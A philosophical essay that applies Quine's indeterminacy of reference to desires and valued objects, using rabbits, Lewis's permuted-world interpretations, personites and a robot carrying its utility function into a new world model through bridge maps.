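Evans thought that Quine had overlooked simplicity. As Williams reads him, Evans held that a theory of what words mean should be simple, and inferred that a predicate should apply to things whose boundaries in space and time speakers are sensitive to. People notice where a rabbit's fur ends and when the rabbit dies, but not the edges of an arbitrary attached part or the start and finish of an instantaneous stage.

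The detailed interpretations in *Gavagai again* give this some support, since the one that uses tiny rabbit parts is the most elaborate of the three. The interpretations that use stages and whole histories are closer in complexity, because each needs some apparatus that the other doesn't.

We can compare interpretations more exactly by counting the bits needed to specify each one. Williams mentions one such measure, Kolmogorov complexity, as an alternative to counting logical symbols. The Kolmogorov complexity of an item is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a chosen programming language.

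Suppose we have specified the ordinary interpretation of a language with ten named objects, and now want to specify a permuted one. We have to say which permutation we mean. There are 10! = 3,628,800 of them, so if we simply number them all, picking one out takes

log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits,

or 22 in whole digits. The permutation that moves nothing costs just as much if it is merely one number among the others. A better code would use a single 0 for "leave everything as it is", and a 1 followed by 22 digits for anything else. The ordinary interpretation then costs 1 bit more than we have already spent, and each of the rest costs 23.

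A different code could give short descriptions to some other permutations, but only to a small fraction of them. There are only 1,023 binary strings with fewer than ten digits, so at most 1,023 of the permutations, or about 0.03 per cent, can have descriptions that short. Descriptions also get much longer as the number of objects grows, and an arbitrary permutation of a thousand objects takes about 8,530 bits to describe.

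Cosmic complements avoid this penalty because a rule generates them. The rule "everything except *x*" is 19 characters long, or 152 bits at eight bits per character. An arbitrary permutation of ten objects takes only 22 bits, but the rule stays the same length however many objects there are, and it is already shorter than an arbitrary permutation at 39 objects. Description length is therefore a strong reason to reject an arbitrary permutation of the world's objects, but a very weak reason to reject cosmic complements, Quine's best-known proxy function.

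In English, the ordinary interpretation is still a few words shorter to state, since "Tabitha" is shorter than "everything except Tabitha". But suppose the basic terms of another language stand for complements, so that its name "Tab" refers to everything in the universe except the cat. To mention the cat, its speakers have to say "everything except Tab". If they stated both interpretations of English in their own language, they would find the complement interpretation shorter than ours.

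Changing the programming language changes the length of a description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. The scrambling of a thousand objects therefore needs a long description in any language that does not have that scrambling built in. But the descriptions of the cat and its complement differ by a few words at most, well within the fixed amount, so a change of language can reverse which is shorter.

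This affects whether simplicity can be evidence about what "Tabitha" refers to. A doctor who explains several symptoms by one disease rather than two treats simplicity as evidence. There is a fact about what is wrong with the patient, and a blood test might show that the simpler diagnosis was mistaken. The two interpretations of "Tabitha" give every sentence the same truth value in every possible world, so no test of which sentences are true could count against the simpler one. We also have no record of past cases in which the simpler of two such interpretations turned out to be right. Simplicity could be evidence here only if something else, such as a causal relation, made one interpretation correct and we had reason to think the simpler one was likely to be it.

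Lewis gave simplicity a different role. He called the preference for natural contents a "constitutive constraint", meaning that scoring well on naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation correct. On this view, there is a fact about reference only if there is a fact about which vocabulary we should measure simplicity in. Lewis thought that physics supplied the vocabulary. Someone who doubts this has no reason to prefer our vocabulary to that of the speakers who start with complements, so for her the preference for simple interpretations is a convention. It resembles Quine's rule that a translator should match short native words with "rabbit" and not "rabbit part", and it would have the same standing as a rule for choosing bridge maps between world models. The convention is sensible because simple interpretations are easier to learn and people who follow it will usually agree. But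 their agreement would come from their shared vocabulary, so it would not be evidence that the speaker had meant the cat.

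## Preferences when objects or whole worlds are permuted

"The gardener wants Flop in the pen" may mean that she ranks possible worlds where Flop is in the pen above those where he is not. It may mean that she ranks the sentence "Flop is in the pen" above "Flop is not in the pen", preferring that the first be true. Or it may mean that she values a particular object, the rabbit Flop. A proxy function leaves both rankings unchanged, so any doubt it raises is about the object she values.

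### Closing the gate

Suppose an agent gives utility 10 to every world in which "Flop is in the pen" is true and 0 to every other world. The sentence will be true with probability 0.9 if the agent closes the gate and 0.4 if the agent leaves it open. Closing the gate has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and leaving it open has 4, so the agent closes the gate.

Now let "Flop" name Flop's cosmic complement, and let "is in the pen" apply to the complements of things in the pen. By the permutation theorem, "Flop is in the pen" is true in the same worlds as before. Each world's probability and utility are also unchanged, so the acts are still worth 9 and 4.

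The ranking of sentences also stays the same. We can score a sentence, as Richard Jeffrey did, by the utility the agent expects if the sentence is true. "Flop is in the pen" then scores 10, "The gate is closed" 9, "The gate is open" 4 and "Flop is not in the pen" 0. These scores depend only on the worlds in which each sentence is true, and a proxy function that reinterprets the whole language does not change which worlds those are.

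Reinterpreting only the name can change which act the agent should prefer. If "Flop" names the complement while "is in the pen" keeps its usual meaning, the sentence is false in every world, because the rest of the universe can't be in the pen. Both acts are then worth 0, and the agent has no reason to close the gate. If "Flop" names Tig the cat, the preference may reverse. Suppose Tig is in the pen with probability 0.2 if the agent closes the gate, because the noise scares him out, and 0.6 if it doesn't. Closing the gate is then worth 2 and leaving it open is worth 6. The agent's behaviour can therefore be evidence against a reinterpretation that changes only some of the terms, but never against one that changes all of them to match.

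We can describe the agent as wanting Flop to be in the pen, or as wanting Flop's complement to be the complement of something in the pen. The same worlds satisfy both wants, so if wanting is only a matter of ranking worlds, these are two descriptions of one want. Anyone who thinks that only the first description names the object the agent values needs some fact that the ranking leaves out. The theorem doesn't rule out such a fact. If the agent values the rabbit, reinterpreting the word "values" doesn't change that, just as reinterpreting "cause" doesn't change what caused an utterance.

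### The rabbit in the shed

So far we have taken the agent's ranking of worlds as given. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) described a more damaging permutation, which changes the ranking itself.

Lewis asked how to work out someone's beliefs and desires from what she perceives and does. In his simplified picture, an interpretation gives each world a probability, for her beliefs before any evidence comes in, and a number for how desirable she finds that world. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence she gets, she then does something with at least as much expected desirability as any alternative. Lewis argued that if a sensible interpretation fits, so do many perverse ones.

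Suppose an agent can press a button that works a feeder for a rabbit in a shed, but never sees inside. We start with a sensible interpretation of the agent, then swap the worlds where the rabbit is fed with those where it is hungry, in both the agent's beliefs and its desires.

| World | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| presses, rabbit fed | 0.3 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
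| presses, rabbit hungry | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 10 |
| doesn't press, rabbit fed | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| doesn't press, rabbit hungry | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

Before the swap, the probability that the rabbit is fed if the agent presses is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, so pressing is worth 7.5. If the agent does not press, the probability is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.167, so not pressing is worth about 1.67. After the swap, the agent wants the rabbit to go hungry and thinks that pressing will probably bring this about. Pressing is still worth 7.5 and not pressing about 1.67.

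We had to swap both the probabilities and the utilities. If we had reversed only the utilities, pressing would have been worth 2.5 and not pressing about 8.33, so the agent would not have pressed the button.

The worlds that one interpretation ranks highest are the ones the other ranks lowest, whereas the reinterpreted agent in the gate example liked exactly the same worlds as before. It matters to the rabbit which interpretation is right. "Fed" and "hungry" have kept their ordinary meanings throughout, so we cannot dismiss the difference as two ways of describing one preference.

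### Why the swap preserves every choice

Let *π* be a permutation of a finite set of worlds that maps each act to itself. That is, if the agent performs act *a* in world *w*, it also performs *a* in *π*(*w*). The new interpretation moves the old numbers along with the worlds:

P′(*π*(*w*)) = P(*w*) and U′(*π*(*w*)) = U(*w*).

Take all the worlds in which the agent does *a*. Because *π* only rearranges these among themselves, their new probabilities are the old ones in a different order and have the same total. So P′(*a*) = P(*a*). The products of probability and utility have also only changed places, so their total over these worlds is the same too. The expected utility of *a* is the second total divided by the first:

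EU′(*a*) = Σ P′(*w*)U′(*w*) ÷ P′(*a*) = Σ P(*w*)U(*w*) ÷ P(*a*) = EU(*a*),

where each sum covers the worlds in which the agent does *a*.

The argument also applies after the agent learns something, if *π* maps every possible piece of evidence to itself, so that the agent gets the same evidence in *w* and *π*(*w*). We can then repeat the argument for the worlds in which the agent gets evidence *e* and does *a*, and the act has the same value after the agent learns *e*. The shed has no window because, if the agent could look in, its evidence would differ between the fed and hungry worlds, and the proof would not cover a swap between them.

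Asking the agent what it wants won't show which objects it values. Its reply, "I want the rabbit fed", is another act, and a permutation that maps each act to itself preserves the value of speaking those words.

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, shows that swapping is only one of many ways to build a rival interpretation. If we group worlds that share the same evidence and acts, choice depends only on each group's total probability and average utility. In our example, we could give both pressing worlds a utility of 7.5 and both of the others about 1.67. The agent would then care only about pressing the button, not about the rabbit, but would behave exactly as before.

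In Williams's example, a man called Karl hits one end of a seesaw to send a pile of banknotes flying towards him. We naturally suppose that he wants to be rich in an ordinary universe. But he might instead believe that things behave in the usual ways only within a few hundred miles of him, and want to be rich in a universe like that. Williams calls this region Karl's bubble. Its size depends on what Karl can perceive and affect directly. For someone in a windowless room, it might be the room. If looking at the night sky gives Karl evidence about the stars themselves, his bubble must include the stars.

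### The choices nobody gets to make

Theorems in decision theory seem to offer something better. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that both Lewis and Davidson relied on a theorem by Ethan Bolker. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the theorem lets us deduce probabilities and utilities that represent the agent's beliefs and desires.

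The theorem starts from preferences between propositions of every kind, including "The rabbit is fed" and "The rabbit is hungry". If we knew which of these two the agent preferred, we could reject the swapped interpretation. But the agent only chooses between pressing and not pressing. As Williams points out, none of us gets to choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies. He considers the reply that God could offer the agent a choice between any proposition and its negation. The agent would still have to signal its choice to God, and the signal would be its immediate act. A perverse interpreter could then say that the agent wants the rabbit hungry and expects God to do the opposite of what it asks.

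Hattiangadi and Stefánsson separately object to starting from preferences. A preference for tea over coffee is already a mental state about tea and coffee, so someone who has only a physical description of the agent cannot begin from it. They argue that interpreters who use the existing theorems must fail to settle which interpretation is correct, exclude ordinary people, or rely on information they could not have.

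### Good news and good results

The proof used our formula for expected utility, which weights each world's value by its probability given the act. Many philosophers, including Lewis, reject this formula because it can recommend an act merely for being good news. If cautious people both buy insurance and live longer, buying insurance is a sign of a long life, but it does not lengthen anyone's life. Causal decision theory therefore divides worlds by their causal background, which is everything that holds independently of the act. It calculates the act's expected utility given each background, then averages the results, weighting each background by the probability the agent gives it, which is the same for every act.

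Williams found that Lewis's swap can fail under this theory. In his example, a politician is deciding whether to announce a progressive tax. The universe beyond her surroundings may be ordinary or full of hellfire. Suppose she gives probability 0.49 to each of the two ordinary worlds and 0.01 to each of the two hellfire worlds, with two of Williams's probabilities adjusted so that the total is 1. The ordinary world where she announces the tax has utility 10, the ordinary world where she keeps quiet has utility 0, and both hellfire worlds have utility −100. Announcing is then worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8.

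If we swap the numbers for the two worlds in which she announces, the probability of the hellfire background rises from 0.02 to 0.5, and the value of announcing falls to −45. She would still announce, because keeping quiet is now worth −50. But if announcing also lowered her utility by 7 in every world, the swap would change what she does. Before the swap, announcing would be worth 0.8 and keeping quiet −2, so she would announce. After it, announcing would be worth −52 and keeping quiet −50, so she would keep quiet.

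Williams also shows how to repair this by exchanging whole backgrounds. If we also swap the two worlds in which the politician keeps quiet, the hellfire background gets a probability of 0.98 and announcing is worth 7.8 again. On this interpretation, she is almost certain that there is hellfire beyond the horizon and is quite content with it. So causal decision theory excludes some perverse interpretations but leaves others that are just as strange.

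### Charity about what people want

Lewis concluded that an interpretation has to do more than fit, not that there is no fact about what people want. It should also be charitable, which for him meant giving the subject attitudes we would think reasonable in someone who has lived her life. If her surroundings have misled her, a charitable interpretation attributes understandable mistakes to her. He counted the presumption in favour of natural contents as part of charity. In Mary's case, this presumption favoured ordinary mushroom soup over soup that turns into a kangaroo.

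That part of charity does little to rule out the swapped interpretation in the case of the rabbit in the shed, since hunger is about as natural a property as being well fed. To reject that interpretation, we have to say that wanting the rabbit fed is more reasonable, given the life the agent has led. This is a judgement about what is worth wanting, which we cannot derive from how natural the properties are.

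The presumption can be overridden. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis discusses "quaddition", which agrees with addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some bound. A person intends to add by default, but she could intend to quadd if she said or thought something that made the ordinary interpretation fit badly. An agent could likewise want the rabbit to starve. Suppose it reads on a label that the button locks the feeder, believes other labels of the same kind, and presses anyway. By the theorem, some interpretation on which it wants the rabbit fed will still fit. But that interpretation has to attribute to the agent an odd distrust of this one label, so it may be more charitable to attribute the unkind desire.

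One difficulty is that people disagree about what is reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same person in three different ways, even if each tried to be charitable. Charity can settle what that person wants only if there are facts about what is reasonable that do not depend on who is judging.

Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, holds that the correct account of someone's beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, given her perceptual evidence. Williams (2021), in a précis of the same title, explains how that evidence gets its content. The metal strip in a thermostat represents a temperature because its function in the device is to bend at that temperature, and he thinks perceptual states represent things in roughly the same way. His theory also relies on facts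 about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action, which he does not try to reduce to anything more basic.

Consistency alone would not rule out a swapped interpretation, which is as consistent as the original. In the review *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz explains that Williams also requires people to respond to reasons. In Pautz's example, someone throws a rock at a woman called Sally and she steps out of its path. We could say that she believes the rock is moving away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that stepping aside will magically bring it back. Williams can reject this interpretation because Sally sees the rock coming and has reason to avoid pain.

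The rock is an easier case than the shed. Sally sees where the rock goes and feels it if it hits her, so each time she steps aside unharmed she gets evidence against the magical belief. The agent outside the shed never gets evidence of this kind. For the shed, Williams has to rely on reasons for desire, and Pautz objects that Williams says much less about these than about reasons for belief. Pautz suggests that experience might supply them, since pain gives Sally a reason to want it to stop. But the agent does not feel the rabbit's hunger. We would need the further ethical claim that an animal's suffering gives anyone a reason to want it fed. If no such claim is true, Williams's theory has no obvious way to rule out the swapped interpretation.

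### Can reasons pick out objects?

Williams also applies his theory to reinterpretations that preserve every truth condition, such as the one with cosmic complements. People explain what they observe by forming generalisations, for example that rabbits run from dogs. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, argues that the twisted properties such reinterpretations assign to our concepts are unfit to explain anything. If a person's concept stood for one of these properties, she would be believing a bad explanation. The ordinary interpretation makes her more responsive to her evidence, so on Williams's theory it is correct.

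In an objection from the philosopher Imogen Dickie, Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. In fact a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet whenever it likes. Redness doesn't explain the balls' movements, so a twisted property would explain them no worse, yet Sally is surely thinking about the ball she is watching. Williams replies that her belief is false but still justified. A hypothesis can be a good explanation of the data without being true, as long as it uses properties of the right sort, and he holds that redness is of that sort even in the demon's world.

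If Williams is right, we have a reason to say that the gardener values rabbits and not their complements. The gardener uses the same concept to explain what rabbits do and to want them in her garden, so whatever determines what it refers to in her beliefs also determines what it refers to in her desires. But this argument requires her desires to contain concepts, and Williams assumes that human thought has parts arranged like the words of a sentence. Pautz describes a possible believer whose brain is a network with no separate state for each belief. If nothing in an agent corresponds to the concept of a rabbit, Williams's argument doesn't apply, and we have only the agent's ranking of worlds to interpret.

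The standard might also be arbitrary. In an interview with the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions (2015), Williams imagined people who say that a table's length is simply 2, where we would say 2 metres. They measure well, but the table has no special connection with the number 2, since their neighbours use feet and get another number. He asked whether a theory that relies on causation or naturalness might involve a similar hidden choice of unit. He counted an ingredient as arbitrary if we could vary it and still achieve the purpose for which we ascribe beliefs and desires. He thought rationality is not arbitrary in this sense, because one purpose of ascribing attitudes is to find people we can engage with by giving them reasons.

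For this purpose, we clearly need to distinguish an agent who wants the rabbit fed from one who wants it hungry, because different news would move them to act. It is less clear that we need to distinguish rabbits from their complements. "Flop is hungry" is true in the same worlds under either interpretation and gives the gardener the same reason to fetch lettuce. Williams can still say that she would be reasoning badly if she thought in terms of complements, but he then needs a reason to care about the difference other than its usefulness in dealing with her.

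### This rabbit and its double

So far we have treated wants as attitudes to propositions, which are true in some worlds and false in others. Everyday language suggests that people also want and expect objects. In the example that opens *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) hears the patter of little feet at home and expects his cat Bruce. In another house, he might expect a cat but no particular cat, and if we follow the grammar, the object of his expectation is an incomplete cat. We can avoid positing such a cat by saying that he expects that a cat will appear.

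Love is harder to treat this way, because "The gardener loves Flop" does not name anything that she wants to be true. Two keepers could both rank all worlds by how good they are for Flop, and agree on the ranking, although one loves him and the other is kind to animals on principle. If love relates a person directly to an object, a ranking of worlds will not tell us whom she loves. We would look at whom she recognises and would grieve for. Lewis's discussion of reference suggests why such evidence picks out the cat Bruce and not the cat-shaped chunk of air and floor that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce has a clear boundary where the density of matter changes, and he has many more effects.

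Now suppose the gardener's shed is on fire and she can rescue either Flop or Mop, who is exactly like him. She rescues Flop. A ranking of worlds can represent her preference if the rabbits have different histories. Perhaps she raised Flop by hand and bought Mop yesterday, and she ranks worlds where the rabbit she raised survives above worlds where it dies. On this account, she would have rescued Mop if she had raised him instead. Some people will say that she then values whichever rabbit fits a description, rather than Flop himself.

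To value Flop whatever his history, the gardener would have to care about the difference between two worlds in which the rabbits trade entire lives. In one, she raises Flop in her kitchen and rescues him from the fire. In the other, she raises and rescues Mop, who is born where Flop was, while Flop lives and dies as Mop did in the first. The two worlds differ only in which rabbit is which. Haecceitists believe that there are such pairs of worlds. Their opponents say that this is one world described twice. If the opponents are right, a ranking of worlds cannot contain the gardener's preference, because there is only one world to rank.

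If the haecceitists are right, she can have the preference, but her behaviour will never show it. Both worlds look the same to her and she does the same things in each, so a permutation that swaps them preserves the value of every act. The proof assumes that seeing Flop and seeing Mop are the same evidence if they look identical. One could deny this, but she could not tell which evidence she had, so it is hard to see how it could guide her.

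Lewis's view allows a preference for one of two duplicates without thisness. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, he takes the contents of beliefs and desires to be properties that people believe or want themselves to have. Suppose a universe has two halves, each with a gardener and a rabbit, that are exactly alike until a fire that only one of the rabbits escapes. Without thisness, a world in which the first rabbit escapes is the same as one in which the second does, so a ranking of worlds cannot represent what either gardener hopes for. But each gardener can want to be someone whose rabbit escapes. She then assigns utilities to places within a world as well as to whole worlds.

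The two gardeners want the same thing in this sense, although they value different rabbits. Lewis makes a similar point about Fred and Ted, who each believe that they have heard of a pretty town called Castlemaine. Their states of mind are alike, but the name reached them from different towns on opposite sides of the world. Which rabbit a gardener values therefore depends on both her ranking and which rabbit she has dealt with. Together these determine whether she values Flop or Mop, but not whether she values Flop or a stage of Flop, because whenever she deals with Flop she also deals with one of his stages.

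## Counting what is valued: rabbits, stages or parts

Rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts always occur together, but not in fixed proportions. A rabbit that lives longer has a longer history, and a heavier rabbit has more matter. So an agent that wants as many gavagai as possible may choose differently depending on which of the three it counts.

### Ten small rabbits or three large ones

Suppose the agent can bring about one of three outcomes, and that the rabbits in each outcome are all alive at the same time:

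- A: ten rabbits that weigh 2 kg each and live for one year
- B: four rabbits that weigh 3 kg each and live for five years
- C: three rabbits that weigh 9 kg each and live for one year

We can count rabbits, but stages and parts need another measure. A year contains infinitely many instants, and five years contain no more, because we can pair the instants of the two periods one to one. The three outcomes therefore tie if we count instantaneous stages. We can instead measure stages by adding up how long the rabbits live, in rabbit-years. Parts overlap, since an ear includes its tip, so we can measure them by how much rabbit is present at a time, in kilograms.

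| What the agent counts | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbits | 10 | 4 | 3 | A |
| stages, in rabbit-years | 10 | 20 | 3 | B |
| parts present at a time, in kilograms | 20 | 12 | 27 | C |

If the parts are momentary as well as small, like Williams's dots, we should measure them in kilogram-years, which gives 20 for A, 60 for B and 27 for C. An agent that counts dots therefore picks B, as does one that counts stages. If B were not available, the agent that counts dots would pick C and the one that counts stages would pick A.

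### Changing what "as many as" means

A follower of Quine would reply that the agent's choices don't settle what it values any more than the linguist's questions settled what "gavagai" means. We reinterpreted "gavagai" but left "as many as" alone. Quine had the translator adjust the number words to suit rabbit parts, and we can adjust "as many as" in the same way. If we count all the stages of one rabbit as one, A contains ten, B four and C three, so an agent that wants as many rabbit stages as possible picks A. The same holds for rabbit parts if we count all the parts of one rabbit as one.

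The same reply works for the other two choices. An agent that picks B may value rabbits, each in proportion to how long it lives, and one that picks C may value rabbits by weight.

| Choice | If the agent values rabbits | If it values stages | If it values parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | each rabbit counts once | all stages of one rabbit count once | all parts of one rabbit count once |
| B | each rabbit counts by its years of life | stages count by their total duration | parts of one rabbit count once at each moment, added up over time |
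| C | each rabbit counts by its weight | stages present at a time count by weight | parts count by weight, with overlaps counted once |

Each row describes a single function from worlds to numbers in three ways. We can infer from the agent's choices which row it belongs in, but not which column.

To recover the numbers as well as the order, we have to offer the agent gambles. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, and can have either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. If its utilities for A, B and C are 10, 4 and 3, it is indifferent when *p* is 1/7, because 1/7 × 10 + 6/7 × 3 = 4. If they are 10, 9 and 3, it prefers B until *p* reaches 6/7. With enough gambles we could work out the whole function, apart from the choice of zero and unit. We would also have to know what the agent believes, since with the rabbit in the shed a change in beliefs hid a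 change in desires.

Picking B does not by itself show that an agent values stages. Inferring this because "as many rabbit-years as possible" is the shortest description of what the agent is after again relies on the preference for simple interpretations, this time applied to desires. That description also does not obviously favour stages, because a rabbit-year may just as well be a year in the life of a rabbit.

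One-to-one proxy functions never change a count, so "as many as" can keep its ordinary meaning. An agent that wants as many cosmic complements of rabbits as possible, in the ordinary sense of those words, picks A. For an agent that picks C, only "rabbit" and the predicates of weight need reinterpreting.

### One rabbit, counted all week

Sider and the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who have their own reasons for thinking that ordinary things are momentary stages, also have to explain why one rabbit in a hutch all Tuesday does not count as infinitely many. So counting all the stages of one rabbit as one is more than a trick to save Quine's argument.

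According to Williams, Sider thinks his view has the advantage of letting "is" keep its strict meaning, so that the statue is the lump of clay. But even Sider reinterprets sameness when he counts things over a period. He counts whole histories, whereas Williams counts temporal counterparts as one. The two methods agree about ordinary rabbits but can disagree about the statue and the clay, which have different histories.

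Ordinary speech also allows different ways of counting. A vet who says she treated 400 rabbits last year may have counted one rabbit three times because it came in three times. So we can reasonably suppose that an agent counts stages by one rule and not another.

Counting parts requires a more contrived reinterpretation of sameness than counting stages does. At any one moment each rabbit has exactly one stage, so a stage theorist can count the rabbits in a hutch at noon without reinterpreting anything, but someone who takes "rabbit" to apply to parts has to reinterpret sameness even then. Williams found no existing theory on which ordinary things are small parts of what we take them to be, and had to construct one by analogy with stages.

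When things split, how we count them can affect what an agent should do. On one standard view, if a person will split in two, two people already share her body. If she will split into a hundred, a hundred people enjoy her breakfast, so someone who wants to maximize enjoyment has a strong reason to feed her first. Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, argue that this view creates a new kind of utility monster, a being whose claim on resources is so large that it outweighs everyone else's. If we instead count her as one person until she splits, her breakfast matters no more than anyone else's.

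### Shorter lives inside a life

The philosopher Mark Johnston argued in 2016 and 2017 that a similar problem arises even if nobody splits. If a person is a whole history made up of stages, there are also shorter stretches of that history, which Johnston calls personites. One example is the stretch that began at her birth and ended five years ago. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* traces personites to the view of persistence that Lewis defended and Quine held before him.

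Kaiserman (2019), in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, sets out Johnston's argument that personites have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake:

1. Every possible person has moral status.
2. If two things are exactly alike in themselves, whatever their relations to other things, then either both have moral status or neither does.
3. Every personite is exactly like some possible person.
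4. So every personite has moral status.

Johnston supports the third step by pointing out that a person could come into existence fully formed, as Athena did from the head of Zeus, and could die suddenly at any time. Such a person's whole life could be just like a stretch of yours.

If the conclusion is true, much of ordinary life looks wrong. Someone who learns Hungarian for a future holiday imposes tedious lessons on personites that will be gone before the holiday. Someone who keeps a promise imposes the work on personites that did not exist when she made the promise. Punishment falls on personites that did not exist at the time of the crime.

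Counting personites could change a ranking of worlds. Suppose a life lasts three years, and consider only stretches made up of whole years. There are six: three of one year, two of two years, and the complete life. If the person takes her lessons in the first year and her holiday in the third, three stretches include the lessons, and two of those three end before the holiday.

Now suppose a treatment would bring her 3 units of pleasure in the second year and 3.5 units of pain in the third. It would leave her 0.5 units worse off, so she should refuse. But the second year belongs to four of the six stretches and the third year to only three. If we add up the effects on all six stretches, we get 4 × 3 − 3 × 3.5 = 1.5, which implies that she should accept. In general, year *k* of a life of *n* years belongs to *k*(*n* − *k* + 1) stretches. In a life of 80 years, the fortieth year would count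 20.5 times as much as the first.

Noonan (2022), in *The Personite Problem and the Stage-Theoretic Reply*, mentions that treating suffering like mass would avoid this double counting. A 2 kg rabbit and a shorter stretch of its history may both be on the scales today, but the scales read 2 kg, not 4. If pain works the same way, each year counts once and the person should refuse the treatment after all. Counting all the stages of one rabbit once is the same kind of compensating change. Noonan suggests that this may be the only option for someone who believes in personites, and notes the standard objection that it treats people as mere containers for good and bad experiences. It also doesn't answer the complaint about the Hungarian lessons if compensation for pain now must go to the very thing that suffered it.

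### Does it matter which of them is the person?

Kaiserman answers Johnston by rejecting the third step. If people are momentary stages, as Sider holds, then nothing that lasts for years is exactly like a possible person, so no personite is. Kaiserman thinks even a person's complete history is no more an object of moral concern than the combination of himself and Mick Jagger, although both are composed of things that do matter. What a person ought to do now depends on her future counterparts under one relation, the one that matters to personal identity.

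Noonan objects that the two views posit the same objects and differ only over what words mean. He imagines a child who will be made to learn Hungarian, then have a brain transplant, then move to Hungary in a new body. On the stage view, the child and the human animal in her chair are now the same stage. But when we call that stage "the animal", what will happen to it depends on later stages of the same organism, so it is true that the animal will suffer through the lessons and never benefit. The stage theorist can say that whether "has moral status" is true of a stage also depends on how we describe it. Noonan points out that Johnston's original opponents could then say something similar and reject the second step, so they would not need to adopt the stage view.

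Montminy and Russo proposed in 2024 that the short-lived thing benefits, because it shares the person's desire for a good time in Hungary and that desire is fulfilled. Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, replies with the example of an overweight dog on a strict diet. The dog will be healthier later, but it has no plans for the future. The dog-like thing that ends when the diet does has no plans either, so it goes hungry without benefiting.

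These disputes show that it can matter which objects have value, but so far only because the answer changes what someone should do. A parent who gives full weight to every personite will rank worlds with Hungarian lessons lower than other parents do. Her disagreement with them is like that between an agent that picks A and one that picks B. "Nobody should suffer without compensation" yields different rankings when applied to people and to personites, just as "as many as possible" did with rabbits and stages. If she adjusts her principles until they yield the usual ranking, her choices no longer depend on whether she values people or personites.

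Dorr and Hawthorne (2024), in *Personites, Plenitude, and Intrinsicality*, describe a community that has made such an adjustment. Its members say that wherever there is one person there are countless others, who differ slightly in when they exist or what they could survive. Where we say "I love you", they say "Each of us loves each of you", and where we count eight people, they count eight groups of overlapping people. Dorr and Hawthorne doubt that the community's members are making any mistake, and think those members should say the same of us.

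Counting every one of these overlapping things would be useless for comparing rescues, because a rescuer would save infinitely many of them whether she saved a hundred people or three. Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that one might instead define a kind of volume for such collections that is roughly proportional to the number of people. This would replace the count with a measure, as rabbit-years did for stages.

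They themselves hold that the overlapping things are not conscious and have no moral status. They think a good person's love and respect single out people from the things that overlap them, but her preferences among possible worlds do not. This is the clearest case for saying that the object valued can matter even when the ranking of worlds stays the same. Their example is an object that exists in exactly the worlds where John is happy, and occupies the same place as all the electrons in those worlds. Someone can prefer those worlds for John's sake without caring about the object.

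Something other than the ranking must then make John the one she loves. Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that love may be like employment, a relation that people can bear to a person but not to the other things in the same chair. But they also think that "person" has many candidate meanings, and that "love" has just as many, each paired with a meaning of "person". "We love people" is true under every such pair, but the objects it refers to differ slightly from pair to pair.

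## Carrying a preference into a new world model

An agent that learns may come to describe the world in new terms and so replace its world model, the set of variables and laws it uses to represent and predict its surroundings. If its utility function covers only the items in the old model, the agent can't rank anything in the new one until it has a bridge map, a rule that matches the items of the two models. Unlike a proxy function, which changes only how we describe an agent, a bridge map helps to produce the agent's behaviour, so permuting it can change what the agent does.

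### Two stores of hay

Suppose a robot looks after two hay stores at a rabbit sanctuary. Its model represents them as "left" and "right". Each is either full or empty, and both start empty. The robot can wait, which changes nothing, or run a feeder, which fills each empty store with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Its only sensor shows how many stores are full. The rabbits eat from just one store, so the designer gave utility 10 to every state in which "left" is full and 0 to the rest. Running the feeder once has an expected utility of 8, and waiting has an expected utility of 0.

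Exchanging left and right is an automorphism of the robot's laws and sensor readings. Only the utility function distinguishes the two stores.

The robot now adopts a new model with stores S1 and S2, which obey the same laws. The new model adds two levers. The first lever sends all the hay to S1, which is then certain to be full while S2 stays empty. The second does the reverse. We can match the models in two ways. Map A takes S1 to be left and S2 to be right, while map B swaps them. Both maps preserve every prediction that the old model made about waiting and feeding.

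| Act | Chance that S1 is full | Chance that S2 is full | Expected utility with map A | Expected utility with map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| run the feeder | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| pull the first lever | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| pull the second lever | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

While the robot has only the first two acts, it does the same thing with either map. Once it can use the levers, it pulls the first lever with map A and the second with map B, and one of these choices leaves the rabbits without hay.

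Suppose an engineer swaps the labels "S1" and "S2" throughout the robot's memory: in its laws, beliefs, utility function and record of what each lever does. If the robot was using map A, its utility now depends on "S2" and its record of the first lever reads "fills S2", so it still pulls the first lever and hay still goes into the same store. If the engineer swaps the labels only in the utility function, the robot pulls the second lever. Likewise, reversing only the utilities changed the agent's choice in the example of the rabbit in the shed.

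Maps A and B therefore express different preferences, whereas "rabbit" and "complement of a rabbit" may describe the same one. The robot's old utility function ranked the model state "left full, right empty" above the model state "left empty, right full". This becomes a ranking of possible worlds only when something connects "left" with one of the stores.

### Matching two models by their laws

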